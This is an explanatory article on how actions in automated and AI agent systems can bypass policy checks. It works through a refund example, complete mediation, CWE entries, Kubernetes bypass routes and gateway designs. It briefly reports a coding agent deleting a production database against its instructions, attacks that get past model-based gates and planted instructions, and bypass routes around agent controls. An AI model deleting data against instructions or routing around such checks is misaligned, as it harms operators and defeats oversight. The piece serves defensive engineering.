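# Alternate execution paths that skip policy checks in automated and AI agent systems

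## What a policy check protects, and how an action can miss it

A policy check determines, before an action happens, whether this caller may do this exact thing now. A gate is the component that blocks the action until the policy check has allowed it. Systems that move money, delete records or send messages usually have a gate, but they usually also have more than one way to reach the same action, such as a queue of waiting jobs, a nightly program or a screen for administrators. Any route other than the one on which the engineers built the gate is an alternate path, or side door. If nothing on that route calls the check, the action goes ahead even when the policy forbids it.

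Security engineers have known since at least the early 1970s that actions can bypass policy checks. AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the steps, make this problem harder to contain. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that programmers of conventional distributed systems fix the possible sequences of calls in code. An agent instead chooses its sequence as it runs, based on its goal and whatever it reads along the way. Two runs of the same task may use different services and have different effects, so permission for one sequence may not cover the other.

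### From a proposed tool call to an effect

A language model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, reads the tool call and runs the function. The function uses a credential to contact another system, such as a payment provider, and requests a change there. That change in the outside world is the effect. The commit point is the moment after which the system that caused the effect can no longer undo it by itself, so a gate has to check the action before then.

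Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes the usual design of a policy check. A policy enforcement point intercepts the request, and a policy decision point looks up the relevant rules and grants or denies it. The rules are stored separately so that people can change them without rewriting the application. The timing of the check matters as much as its rules. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the requests programs make to the operating system, defines mediation as intercepting and evaluating a request before the operating system carries it out, so a denied operation never takes effect. Monitoring software that raises an alarm afterwards may be useful, but it cannot prevent the operation.

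A sentence in the model's instructions is not a policy check either. Baracaldo calls this approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to change nothing. The instruction may well have made the deletion less likely, but it could not stop the tool call once the model had produced it.

### One refund on the intended route

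Take an invented online shop whose customer-support agent can issue refunds. The shop has two rules. A refund above $100 needs a person's approval, and all refunds together may not exceed $5,000 a day. A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine arrived broken, and the refund goes like this:

1. The model writes a tool call for a refund of $140 on that order, to the card that paid for it.
2. The harness passes the call to the gate, together with the identity of the agent.
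3. The gate compares $140 with the $100 limit, finds no approval and holds the call. A supervisor sees the order, the amount and the card on her screen, and approves.
4. The gate adds $140 to the $3,200 that the shop has already refunded that day. The sum is $3,340, which is under the cap, so the gate reserves the $140, records its decision and releases the call.
5. The tool sends the request to the payment provider. The provider accepts it, and the shop can no longer recall the money by itself.

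Without the reservation in step 4, two agents could both claim the last of a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang therefore require a system to check the limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. With $4,900 already used, two $90 refunds could each pass a simple comparison with the cap but together exceed it.

Both rules held here because the call went through the gate. In this example the payment provider has no copy of either rule. It would accept $140 or $14,000 from any program that holds the shop's credential, and the shop has other machinery that can end in a refund:

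- A queue is a list of stored jobs that wait for a program to carry them out.
- A worker is a program that takes jobs from a queue and carries them out later.
- A retry is a further attempt at a request that failed or got no answer.
- A callback is a message from an outside system, such as "payment settled", that starts more code in the shop.
- A batch job is a program that works through many records in one run, often overnight.
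- An admin API is the interface through which staff tools change records or issue refunds directly.

None of these passes through the gate unless somebody has built it to.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. If the wall has a second, unguarded door, a request can reach the object without being checked.

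They draw three consequences from the principle, all of which apply to the shop. Complete mediation must cover initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, including the retry after a crash and the administrator's repair tool. The system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since.

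Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why unwanted access paths last so long. The design errors that create them do not show up in normal use, because nobody is trying to exercise those paths. In the shop, a refund that skips the gate looks the same to the customer as one that passed it, so nobody complains. For the same reason, Saltzer and Schroeder make refusal the default. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for picking out what to forbid tends to let things through. A system fails closed if it refuses the action when the check cannot be made, and fails open if it lets the action through.

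The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor for this purpose, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can destroy its protection.
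- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, or that programs always invoke it.

Anderson comments on the second requirement that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study applies this to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was too large to serve as the guard itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The shop gets into the same position if it exempts a nightly refund job from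 the gate because the finance team wrote it. That job then becomes part of the gate and needs the same protection and scrutiny.

### Standard names for the flaw

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists software and hardware mistakes that can become vulnerabilities. Three of its entries are closely related. The broadest, *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", covers any product that does not sufficiently protect all the paths a user can take to a restricted function or resource. MITRE advises people classifying a real bug to look for a narrower entry first. The parent entry of CWE-424 is "Not Using Complete Mediation".

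MITRE's *CWE-288* describes a product that requires authentication, or proof of who is calling, but has an alternate path or channel that does not. *CWE-420* covers protection more generally, and describes a product that protects its primary channel but gives an alternate channel less protection. If the shop has an old web address that accepts refund requests without a login, that is CWE-288. If its admin API requires a login but does not enforce the $100 rule, CWE-420 fits better. Both defects also fall under CWE-424.

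MITRE lists CWE-288 and CWE-420 as peers, notes that they overlap, and gives one example under both, a product that locks out password guessers at its graphical interface but not at its API. It recommends different fixes, however. For CWE-288, it advises routing all access through a single choke point and checking permission at every access. For CWE-420, it advises identifying every alternate channel and giving each the same protection as the main one, which works only for channels that somebody has found.

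None of the three definitions covers when a check runs or whose rights it looks up. Both matter for agents, whose work may wait in a queue for hours and then run under another program's account.

### Three ways to miss the check

An action can miss its policy check because the system never runs the check on the action's execution path, ran it earlier for a different action or under different conditions, or runs it with the wrong identity.

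In the simplest case, the code never calls the check. A nightly batch job in the shop reads a table of returned goods and sends refunds straight to the payment provider. Because it never contacts the gate, it will pay out $400 without an approval and continue past $5,000. A fallback can bypass the gate less visibly, for example when the gate does not respond within two seconds and the retry code sends the refund anyway. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for agent gates, warns against this kind of fail-open fallback inside normal retry logic. It also requires an enforcing gate to cover retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a vendor's software library and background workers before any of them causes an effect.

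Other recent designs state this limit explicitly. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) excludes from its guarantee any route with side effects that a deployment leaves outside the gate. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) makes the same exclusion and calls for each deployment to list every path by which a program under its rules can change anything outside its boundary.

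*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) is the best attempt so far to measure how often actions miss a policy check in practice. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, and eight designs that differ in where they place the control, including one with no control. An action counts as checked if it crosses the control, as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and as bypassed if it crosses neither the control nor any other barrier. Five of the 15 paths bypass every design whose control sits above the kernel, the core of the operating system. These five include jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and background processes that outlive the tool call. This result comes mostly from reasoning about the designs. The test workload exercises four of the 15 paths, including only one of these five. The result is therefore good evidence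 that such gaps exist, but little evidence of how often agents go through them.

Developers can also miscount the paths in their own systems. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate for agent tools inside an operating system, first claimed that all 123 paths were mediated. That claim was withdrawn after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. The revised paper still claims complete mediation for two kinds of access, including tool calls, and discloses six ungated paths among the operating system's own calls.

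A stale check is harder to spot because the check did run. At ten in the morning, the gate correctly allows an $80 refund and queues it, but doesn't reserve the amount against the daily limit. By the time the worker picks up the job that afternoon, the day's total is $4,950, and the refund takes it over the limit to $5,030. The action itself can also change after the check. The supervisor approves $140, someone edits the stored job to $410, and the job is still marked as approved when the worker picks it up. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) therefore requires a system that resumes held work to bind the approval to every part of the stored request that the policy depends on.

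Credentials can also go stale or grant too much. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that permission correctly but then issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail. The mail service verifies the credential correctly, and would also deliver to Bob. Remembered decisions can go stale too. Baracaldo notes that ShieldAgent, a guard that retrieves past workflows labeled "safe" as examples for judging new ones, could have problems if the person behind an old workflow has since left the company.

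A policy check can run at the right moment on the right action and still apply the wrong rules because it was given the wrong identity. The principal is the person or agent on whose authority an action happens. A service identity is the account under which a program runs, and it often has wider rights than the principal it serves. The shop's worker might run under an account that may refund any amount, because the warehouse needs that for bulk returns. If the support agent queues a $300 refund and the worker presents its own account to the gate, the gate approves the refund because the agent's $100 limit doesn't apply to that account. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* assigns the fix to the platform, which attaches the agent's identity to each tool call, outside the arguments that the agent controls. The gate then uses that identity to choose the rules. Without this,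 an agent could avoid its own narrow rules and act with the full rights of its owner.

### A gate that decides badly

A different problem arises when a gate receives the right request, at the right time and with the right identity, but allows something it should have refused. If someone at the shop sets the approval limit to $1,000 instead of $100, the $140 refund goes out without a supervisor's approval, even though it passed through the check. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, tests this kind of failure. Under a deliberately permissive policy, an undesirable action obtained valid authority and went through. The paper concludes that exact binding "cannot repair a policy that authorizes the wrong action".

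Gates that use a language model as the judge also have this problem. Baracaldo reports that an attack called FragFuse defeated the model-based access checks of four agents, and also three guard systems. The requests reached those checks, which allowed them.

This distinction determines what needs fixing. When a refund looks suspicious, the shop can search the gate's log for a decision that matches its amount, recipient, time and principal. If there is one, the rule or the judge needs correcting, and rerouting the queue will not help. If there is none, the gate never checked that refund, so a better rule would not have changed the outcome.

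## Listing every route to an action

A refund that matches no decision in the gate's log reveals a side door, but only after the money has gone. To find side doors earlier, the shop needs a list of every route to a refund.

Testing the gate does not produce a list of every route to an action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a standard for releasing high-risk AI actions, ties each allowed action to a single-use permit. Its sample program for money transfers gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases and in all 15 checks on the issue, expiry and use of permits. In each of 100 further trials, 32 requests competed for one permit and exactly one succeeded. The paper does not count these results as evidence of complete mediation, because they only concern requests that reach the gate.

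### Working backwards from the effect

The procedure starts at the effect and works back to whatever sets it off.

1. Name the effects that matter, as changes in the outside world. "Money leaves the shop's account" is an effect. "The refund function runs" is only one way to cause it.
2. For each effect, find every credential that can cause it. The best place to look is the system that carries out the effect, since that system determines which credentials it accepts.
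3. For each credential, find every program and person holding it, including copies in configuration files, backups and password managers.
4. For each holder, find everything that can trigger it, such as a customer's message, a clock, a new row in a table or an engineer at a keyboard.

Each combination of a trigger, a holder and a credential is one route.

This works because the payment provider issues a refund only when the request includes a credential it accepts. Every route to a refund must therefore use one of the credentials found in step 2, and the provider can usually list them all, even though nobody can list every event that might lead to a refund.

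*From Intent to Execution Grant* recommends much the same order: identifying every component that can produce the protected effect, restricting the other paths to that authority, and making the components that act check the permit first. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also organises its review by effect. It examines 24 "sinks", the points where an agent's action takes effect, and leaves the policy's author to work out which other entry points could bypass the gate at each one. Neither paper offers a way to automate that judgement.

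If the support agent can send a $140 gift card but nobody listed gift cards in step 1, the later steps will miss them. The list of effects should also include edits to the data the gate relies on, because anyone who can change the $100 limit, the stored approvals or the day's running total can get a refund past the gate without changing the refund code.

In step 2, the people who can create new credentials matter as much as the existing credentials. Step 3 is probably the hardest, because the provider has a record of the keys it issued but not of who has copied them. If the provider's access log shows a key in use from a network address that no known holder uses, the shop has missed a holder.

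Step 4 often needs repeating. For example, a warehouse employee who can add a row to the returns table can cause a refund without a payment key, so the search should continue from the table to everyone who can write to it. It should stop only at something the shop does not control, such as a customer or the clock.

### Seven routes to one refund

Suppose the shop follows this procedure for one effect, a refund paid from its account. The provider's settings page shows that three keys have refund rights and no personal login does.

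The agent's refund tool and a small program that carries out approved requests both hold the support key. Four programs share the back-office key: the retry worker, the nightly batch job, the program that handles the provider's callbacks, and the staff dashboard. The last key belongs to a maintenance script. An engineer wrote the script two years ago to repair refunds after an outage, and nobody has deleted it.

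The table below lists the routes to a refund. Where the gate made no decision, the delay starts at the event that established that the refund should happen, such as an employee marking a return as received.

| Route | Trigger | Identity used | Delay between decision and effect | Does a gate inside the agent framework see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live tool call | The model writes a refund call during a chat | Support key, with the agent's identity attached | Under a second | Yes |
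| Resume after approval | A supervisor approves after the agent's run has ended | Support key, under the approval program's account | Minutes to days | No |
| Retry worker | The provider did not answer the first request | Back-office key, under the worker's account | Seconds to hours | No |
| Nightly batch | The clock, at 2 a.m. | Back-office key, under the batch account | Up to a day | No |
| Payment provider's callback | "Payment settled" arrives for an order the customer has already cancelled | Back-office key, under the callback program's account | One to three days | No |
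| Staff dashboard | An employee clicks "refund" | Back-office key, after the employee's own login | Seconds | No |
| Maintenance script | An engineer runs it by hand on a saved list of failed refunds | Its own payment key | Days to weeks | No |

A gate inside an agent framework usually wraps each tool so that a call runs the check before the tool. The gate checks only the calls that the framework makes. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a control system for fleets of agents, likewise has no guarantees for actions that bypass its checks.

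Even the "yes" in the first row depends on someone having wrapped the refund tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the stop and approval controls in agent frameworks, notes that if a developer forgets a wrapper, the tool runs unchecked and nothing reports the omission. A gate closer to the payment provider could cover more of the routes in the table.

In the second row, the supervisor approves after the agent's run has ended, for example the next morning. The approval program then reads the stored call from a database and sends it directly to the provider. The $140 refund for the coffee machine also waited for a supervisor, but she approved it while the run was still open, so the gate released the call. The gate did check an earlier version of the late-approved request, as it checked the first attempt before a retry, but it made no decision in the last four rows.

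The identity column also shows that four programs share the back-office key, so the shop can't use the provider's records to tell a batch refund from one an employee issued. If each program had its own key, the records would show which route each refund took, and the shop could revoke one key without stopping the other three programs.

For now, the shop can claim coverage of one route in seven. *ZeroGate* requires operators to exclude uncovered routes from any claim about enforcement, and to label the places where software observes actions but doesn't block them. The fraction doesn't show how much refund money each route carries. Either the live tool call or the nightly batch might carry nine-tenths of all refunds, so the shop should also record the volume on each route before deciding which to repair first.

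*From Intent to Execution Grant* adds a useful cover sheet for such a table. A deployment should state:

- which effects it protects
- which components can produce them
- where those components check the permit
- which components and keys it trusts
- which alternative paths it has closed
- which failures it leaves out of account

The shop's honest answer to the fifth item would be "none yet".

### What a search forwards misses

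Following function calls forward from the support agent's code can miss routes that pass through a database or queue. Most engineers would start this way, listing the agent's tools and tracing each call to the payment provider. This quickly finds the live tool call, but the function calls end at the approval step, where the code writes the held request to a database. A separate program reads that database, and the agent's code doesn't refer to that program. The retry worker has the same kind of gap, because the first program leaves a job in a queue and does nothing further with it.

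A careful engineer would find both of those routes by checking what reads the database and the queue. But no chain of calls leads from the chat window to the remaining four. A clock starts the nightly batch, the provider sends the callback, and employees use the dashboard and run the script. A forward search could find each of these routes if it began in the right place, but the engineer would already have to know about the route to begin there. A forward search also has no obvious end, whereas an engineer searching backward can at least check off each key on the provider's list.

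Automated code searches can also miss routes. *Stop Means Stop* describes its code scanner as best-effort. The scanner finds direct calls to functions registered as having effects, but misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

Searching forwards is still worth doing, mainly as a check on step 1. For example, an engineer reading the agent's list of tools would notice that the agent can send gift cards.

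### A published inventory

The official documentation for Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, includes an inventory of this kind. Users and outside services normally reach a cluster through its API server. The server keeps an audit log and runs admission controllers, which are checks that can refuse a request. The page *Kubernetes API Server Bypass Risks* lists four ways around these controls and gives advice for each.

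- **Static Pods.** A Pod is a set of containers, or packaged programs, that run together. The kubelet, the program that manages Pods on each machine, can load them directly from a directory or a web address. If such a Pod fails admission control, the kubelet does not register it with the API server but runs it anyway. The page advises operators to enable this feature only where a machine needs it, to restrict who can write to the directory or change the kubelet's settings, and to audit access to both.
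- **The kubelet API.** The kubelet has its own interface, which can return logs and run commands in the containers on its machine. Direct calls to it skip both admission control and the audit log. By default, the interface accepts anonymous callers, although most providers change this. The page advises proper authentication, a network limit on who can reach the interface, and narrow permissions in place of a general one.
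- **The etcd API.** Etcd is the database that holds the cluster's data, and direct access to it also skips admission control and the audit log. Only the API server and backup tools need this access. The page advises operators to protect the private keys, to use the authority that issues etcd's certificates for nothing else, and to consider a network limit.
- **The container runtime socket.** This is the local connection through which the kubelet starts containers. Anyone with access to it can launch new ones. The page advises operators to reserve it for the root user where possible, to isolate the kubelet from other programs, and to keep containers from reaching the socket through shared directories.

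The shop could copy this format. Each entry identifies a route, explains what it exposes and recommends a fix. The page also warns that the audit log doesn't record changes made directly through the kubelet API or etcd, so an operator searching the log for unauthorised changes would miss them.

The inventory should record what each credential can actually do as well as why it was created, because the two can differ. Etcd gives full access to anyone holding a certificate from an authority it trusts, and that typically includes certificates meant only for health checks. On the kubelet, the harmless-sounding "get" permission also allows commands to run inside containers. The shop's maintenance key could likewise allow more than its creator intended.

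The advice makes the four routes harder to reach without adding admission control to any of them. This is reasonable for a database that only two kinds of program should ever contact. Restricting access would also suit the shop's maintenance script, though deleting the script and its key would be better. It would do little for the nightly batch, which has to issue refunds and therefore needs to send them through the policy check.

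The Kubernetes page covers only Kubernetes' own components. A company that runs a cluster has to add its deployment tools, cloud accounts and any other credentials to the list. The list also needs updating even when no new route appears. For example, the page's latest revision, in January 2026, strengthened the warnings about the misleading "get" permission.

### What the OpenClaw advisories show

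OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's machine and takes instructions through messaging services. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories about it by the part of the system affected. One of the three recurring structural conditions they identify is that each part makes its own trust decisions, with no policy enforced across all of them. In their main example, an interface for sending commands to the user's machine also accepted changes to the list of commands that needed no approval. The developers fixed this by blocking those changes through that interface.

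The judgement is based on a close reading of selected patches and one case that combines three advisories. The paper gives no coding rules, no measure of agreement between readers and no count of the advisories that show the condition. Some of its figures are also out of date. Its detailed discussion of messaging channels still uses 35 advisories from a February sample of 190, while the full set has 119. The best evidence that the condition is "recurring" is 13 advisories in which the code for different messaging services, each with its own check, relied on a sender name that the sender could change. This makes the diagnosis plausible, but it doesn't show how common the condition is.

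A second study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), has firmer methods but a broader question. It classified 342 reports about OpenClaw from Reddit and GitHub. Two people reviewed each report independently and agreed exactly on more than 95% of them, and a third settled the rest. Access-control weaknesses were the largest group, with 184 of the 521 weaknesses recorded (35.3%). That group mixes weak logins and overly broad permissions with missing checks, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable. The result is consistent with the diagnosis of Suwansathit and colleagues, but it does not show how many of OpenClaw's routes lack a policy check, because neither study began by listing the routes.

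## Where to put the check

The gate in the shop's agent framework covers one refund route in seven, mainly because of where it sits. The shop could put a policy check in four places between a customer's message and the payment provider:

- the entry point, where the message arrives
- a hook inside the agent framework, meaning code that the framework runs just before each tool call
- a gateway, which is a separate program between the agent and its tools
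- the resource that performs the effect

The resource in this example belongs to the payment provider, a separate company that has no copy of the shop's rules. The closest place the shop can put the check is in a refund service, a small program of its own that holds the only key the provider accepts for refunds. The last row of the table assumes the shop has built one. A route counts as covered only if the check examines the actual refund, including its amount, before the money leaves.

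| Position | What it sees | Refund routes covered | Who can switch it off | What happens when it is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point of the support chat | The customer's login and message, but no refund yet | None | The web team | New chats stop, and the other routes carry on |
| Hook in the agent framework | The tool call, its arguments and the conversation | Live tool call | The agent's developers, and any code in the same process | The agent's refunds stop, or go out unchecked if the hook fails open |
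| Gateway between agent and tools | The tool call, the agent's identity and the tool's reply | Live tool call, plus any route whose key the gateway holds | The platform team | Refunds through the gateway stop, and programs with their own keys carry on |
| Refund service in front of the provider | The amount, card, order, calling program and day's total | All seven | The payments team, and anyone who can create new keys at the provider | All refunds stop |

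### Two checks at the wrong layer

A check at the entry point can identify the customer and their orders, but it runs before the model has proposed anything, so there is no amount to compare with $100. The staff dashboard has its own entry point, where an employee's click includes an amount, but a check there covers only the dashboard.

Many websites check logins only at the entry point, and in 2025 a flaw in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, exposed some of them. Next.js lets developers write middleware, code that runs before a request reaches the page or function that answers it. To prevent endless loops, the framework recognised its own requests by an internal header, a labelled line in a web request. It did not check where the header came from, so outsiders could add it to their own requests and skip the middleware, including any login check in it (Next.js, *CVE-2025-29927*,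 2025).

The Next.js maintainers released patches for versions 12 to 15 that restore the check, and told anyone who couldn't upgrade to block outside requests carrying the header. *Next.js Middleware Authorization Bypass*, a notice from DIVD, a Dutch group that tracks vulnerabilities, also lists later releases of version 11 as affected, but the maintainers list no patch for those.

The other repair is to add a second check further in. According to Next.js, the flaw matters to sites that rely on middleware for security and don't validate the request again later. An account page that verified the login itself would have refused the request. Such a check would also have helped between 27 February, when the developers received the first report, and 17 March, when they released the first fixed version. *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), from Vercel, the company behind the framework,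 explains that the report got lower priority because it described only old versions.

The Linux kernel has a similar problem at a lower level. A program normally opens a file or a network connection by making a system call to the kernel. Many sandboxes use a filter called seccomp, which inspects each system call and blocks the forbidden ones. In 2019 Linux gained io_uring, a faster interface in which the program writes its requests into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries out these requests without a separate system call for each. A filter that forbids the system call for opening a connection therefore doesn't block a connection requested through the queue. It can inspect at most the calls that create the queue and announce new entries.

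Linux also runs checks deeper inside the kernel, just before its code uses a file or network socket, and security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor make their decisions there. Ordinary file and network operations go through these checks however the request arrived, so the modules' rules still apply to queued requests. An operator who relies on a system-call filter should either make it refuse the call that creates the queue or disable io_uring altogether, and should enforce rules about files and connections in these deeper checks.

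### Knight Capital's missing check

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed orders internally. Orders then went to SMARS, a router that took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more "child" orders to the exchanges.

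In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight SMARS servers; a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, without retesting the function. On 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customers' parent orders were filled.

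SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

The erroneous orders originated inside SMARS, past all the earlier checks. Better screening of the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. The SEC found that Knight lacked controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders "at a point immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". Its simple example of such a control is comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. SMARS did cap the price of orders, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

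Knight's financial limits did not stop the orders either. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block an order. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made and relied on people watching it.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The missing check was one of several faults, as the SEC also criticised how Knight installed code, kept unused code and responded to incidents. But adding the check was probably the one fix that would have limited the loss whatever caused the bad orders.

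The equivalent in the shop would be a faulty worker sending one approved $140 refund 500 times. The gate near the agent would check only one refund, but a refund service would check each of them, and the $5,000 cap would stop the run after 35 at most.

### The case for a hook in the framework

A check close to the provider has access to the amount and the card but not the reason for the refund. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue for checking inside the framework because whether an action is safe can depend on the reason for it. In their example, an agent emails a summary to someone outside the company. The email is safe if its text depends only on a public document, but an email sent with the same tool is unsafe if the agent has also read a secret file and a document in which an outsider has planted instructions.

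The FORGE system places hooks at calls to the language model, at the point where the framework starts a tool, and in common libraries for web requests. The hooks record which messages and results fed into each later step. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it and its recorded history against written rules. One rule blocks any email to an outside address that depends on both untrusted and secret material. If FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else.

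Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that research the side effects of drugs. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests to a US drug-label database in 15 trials. With it they made none, and their answers were still correct in all 15 trials. Results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to planted instructions. FORGE's history-based rules cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Even with the history available, it's hard to write rules that stop attacks without blocking legitimate work.

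Hooks are also easy to install. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that needs two lines of code and works with 14 agent frameworks. It patches the library the agent uses to call its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the hook pauses the agent and requests a decision from a separate server. The system blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The suite consists of known attack techniques, and the system's detection patterns target the same categories, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would block new ones.

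*AEGIS* does not cover calls made outside the patched library, despite its subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". In the shop, it would miss a refund that a supervisor approves the next morning, because the approval program never contacts a model. FORGE's hooks in the web libraries could catch that refund only if the shop also installed FORGE in the approval program. To cover all seven routes, the shop would have to install FORGE in every program that can issue a refund. Even then, FORGE gives no guarantee for code that opens a network connection without using those libraries.

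A hook that runs in the agent's own process is also open to tampering. FORGE's guarantee assumes that its rules forbid any action that could change the policy or the state of the process. That assumption is hard to defend if code that the agent writes can run in the same process.

### The case for a check outside the agent's process

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, written at the data company Redpanda, argues for "out-of-band" enforcement, in which a separate program applies a policy that the agent cannot change, choose or bypass. Its argument starts with an agent that needs to summarise one project's issues but may hold a credential that can read many projects. The system that stores the projects will accept all of those reads as valid, and instructions in the prompt can't enforce a limit of one project.

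The paper proposes a proxy that every tool call and every reply must pass through. The proxy can refuse, hold or narrow a call before it runs, and can remove records and fields from a reply before it reaches the model. The data owner sets the upper limit on what any agent may do, and the person who builds an agent can only restrict it further.

The evaluation used 3,621 trials with four models and mock versions of two ticket systems. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, agents with only instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, and agents behind the proxy failed in 0.2%. The agents behind the proxy fulfilled fewer requests (60.9% against 79.1%), but their rate of doing useful work safely was 21.8 percentage points higher. The evaluation didn't cover production write controls or lasting human approvals,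 so it is better evidence about reading data than about issuing refunds.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview as of April 2026, applies the same idea to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP has no built-in policy check before a tool runs. The toolkit adds one between the agent's side of the connection and the tool servers, which can allow a call, deny it or require approval. It checks each call separately and can't yet detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls. For example, five $90 refunds to the same card would each pass a $100 limit.

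### Making a gateway unavoidable

A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. Suppose the shop installs one between the agent and the refund tool but leaves the support key in the tool's configuration file. Any code that can read the file can still send a refund request straight to the provider, and the gateway will have no record of it.

The more reliable fix is for the shop to create a new key, give it only to the gateway and revoke the old one. If the gateway holds the support key, it covers the live tool call and the refund approved the next morning. The back-office key adds the retry worker, the nightly batch, the callback and the dashboard, and the maintenance key adds the last route. A gateway that holds all three keys is the same as the refund service in the table.

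Custody also exposes routes the shop has forgotten. When a program uses an old key, the provider returns an error, and somebody notices that refunds have stopped. If the old key still worked, the program would keep bypassing the gateway unnoticed.

If the shop can't move a credential, or the resource doesn't ask for one, the shop can block network access instead. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design that combines both methods for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent can connect only to the gateway, the model and the DNS service, so it can't reach the cluster's API server directly. The programs behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing the cluster. The shop could block its support agent in the same way, but this wouldn't restrict a nightly batch on another machine.

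The design adds a check at the resource. A rule in the API server forbids agents from deleting the main kinds of workload or reducing their running copies to zero. The rule still applies if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen agent credential. However, it recognises agents by their account group, so it would miss a request made under an account outside that group. Operators must therefore check which accounts the programs behind the gateway use. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of the design.

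### Knowing the purpose or seeing the routes

These designs suggest a trade-off, because a check near the agent can use information about what the action is for, while a check near the effect covers more of the routes to it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, describes the same division between the harness and the network. A check in the harness can distinguish a read from an update and restrict the arguments. A check in the network covers any program whose traffic passes through it, including programs that the agent starts, but it can often inspect only the destination of each connection.

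The trade-off is uneven because a request can carry information about its purpose. In Silverlock's model, each task gets a short-lived credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. A refund service could read those details and apply different rules to the support agent and the warehouse. As with the agent's identity, the platform has to attach these details, not the agent. A complete history like the one FORGE keeps would be much harder to send with each request.

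The shop cannot fix a hook's poor coverage in the same way, because more detail about the conversation would not include the nightly batch's refunds. This matters for the daily cap, which applies to all refunds together. A hook that counted only the agent's refunds might show $3,340 when the batch had already paid another $1,600. It would then allow a $90 refund that brings the day's total to $5,030.

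The nightly batch, the callback, the dashboard and the maintenance script don't start from a conversation with the agent, so checking these routes near the provider loses no information about the agent's purpose.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) offers some evidence about which rules need to be near the agent. It tested a customer-service agent on airline tasks in which the tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, adding four checks before the tools raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden changes, extra checks added little.

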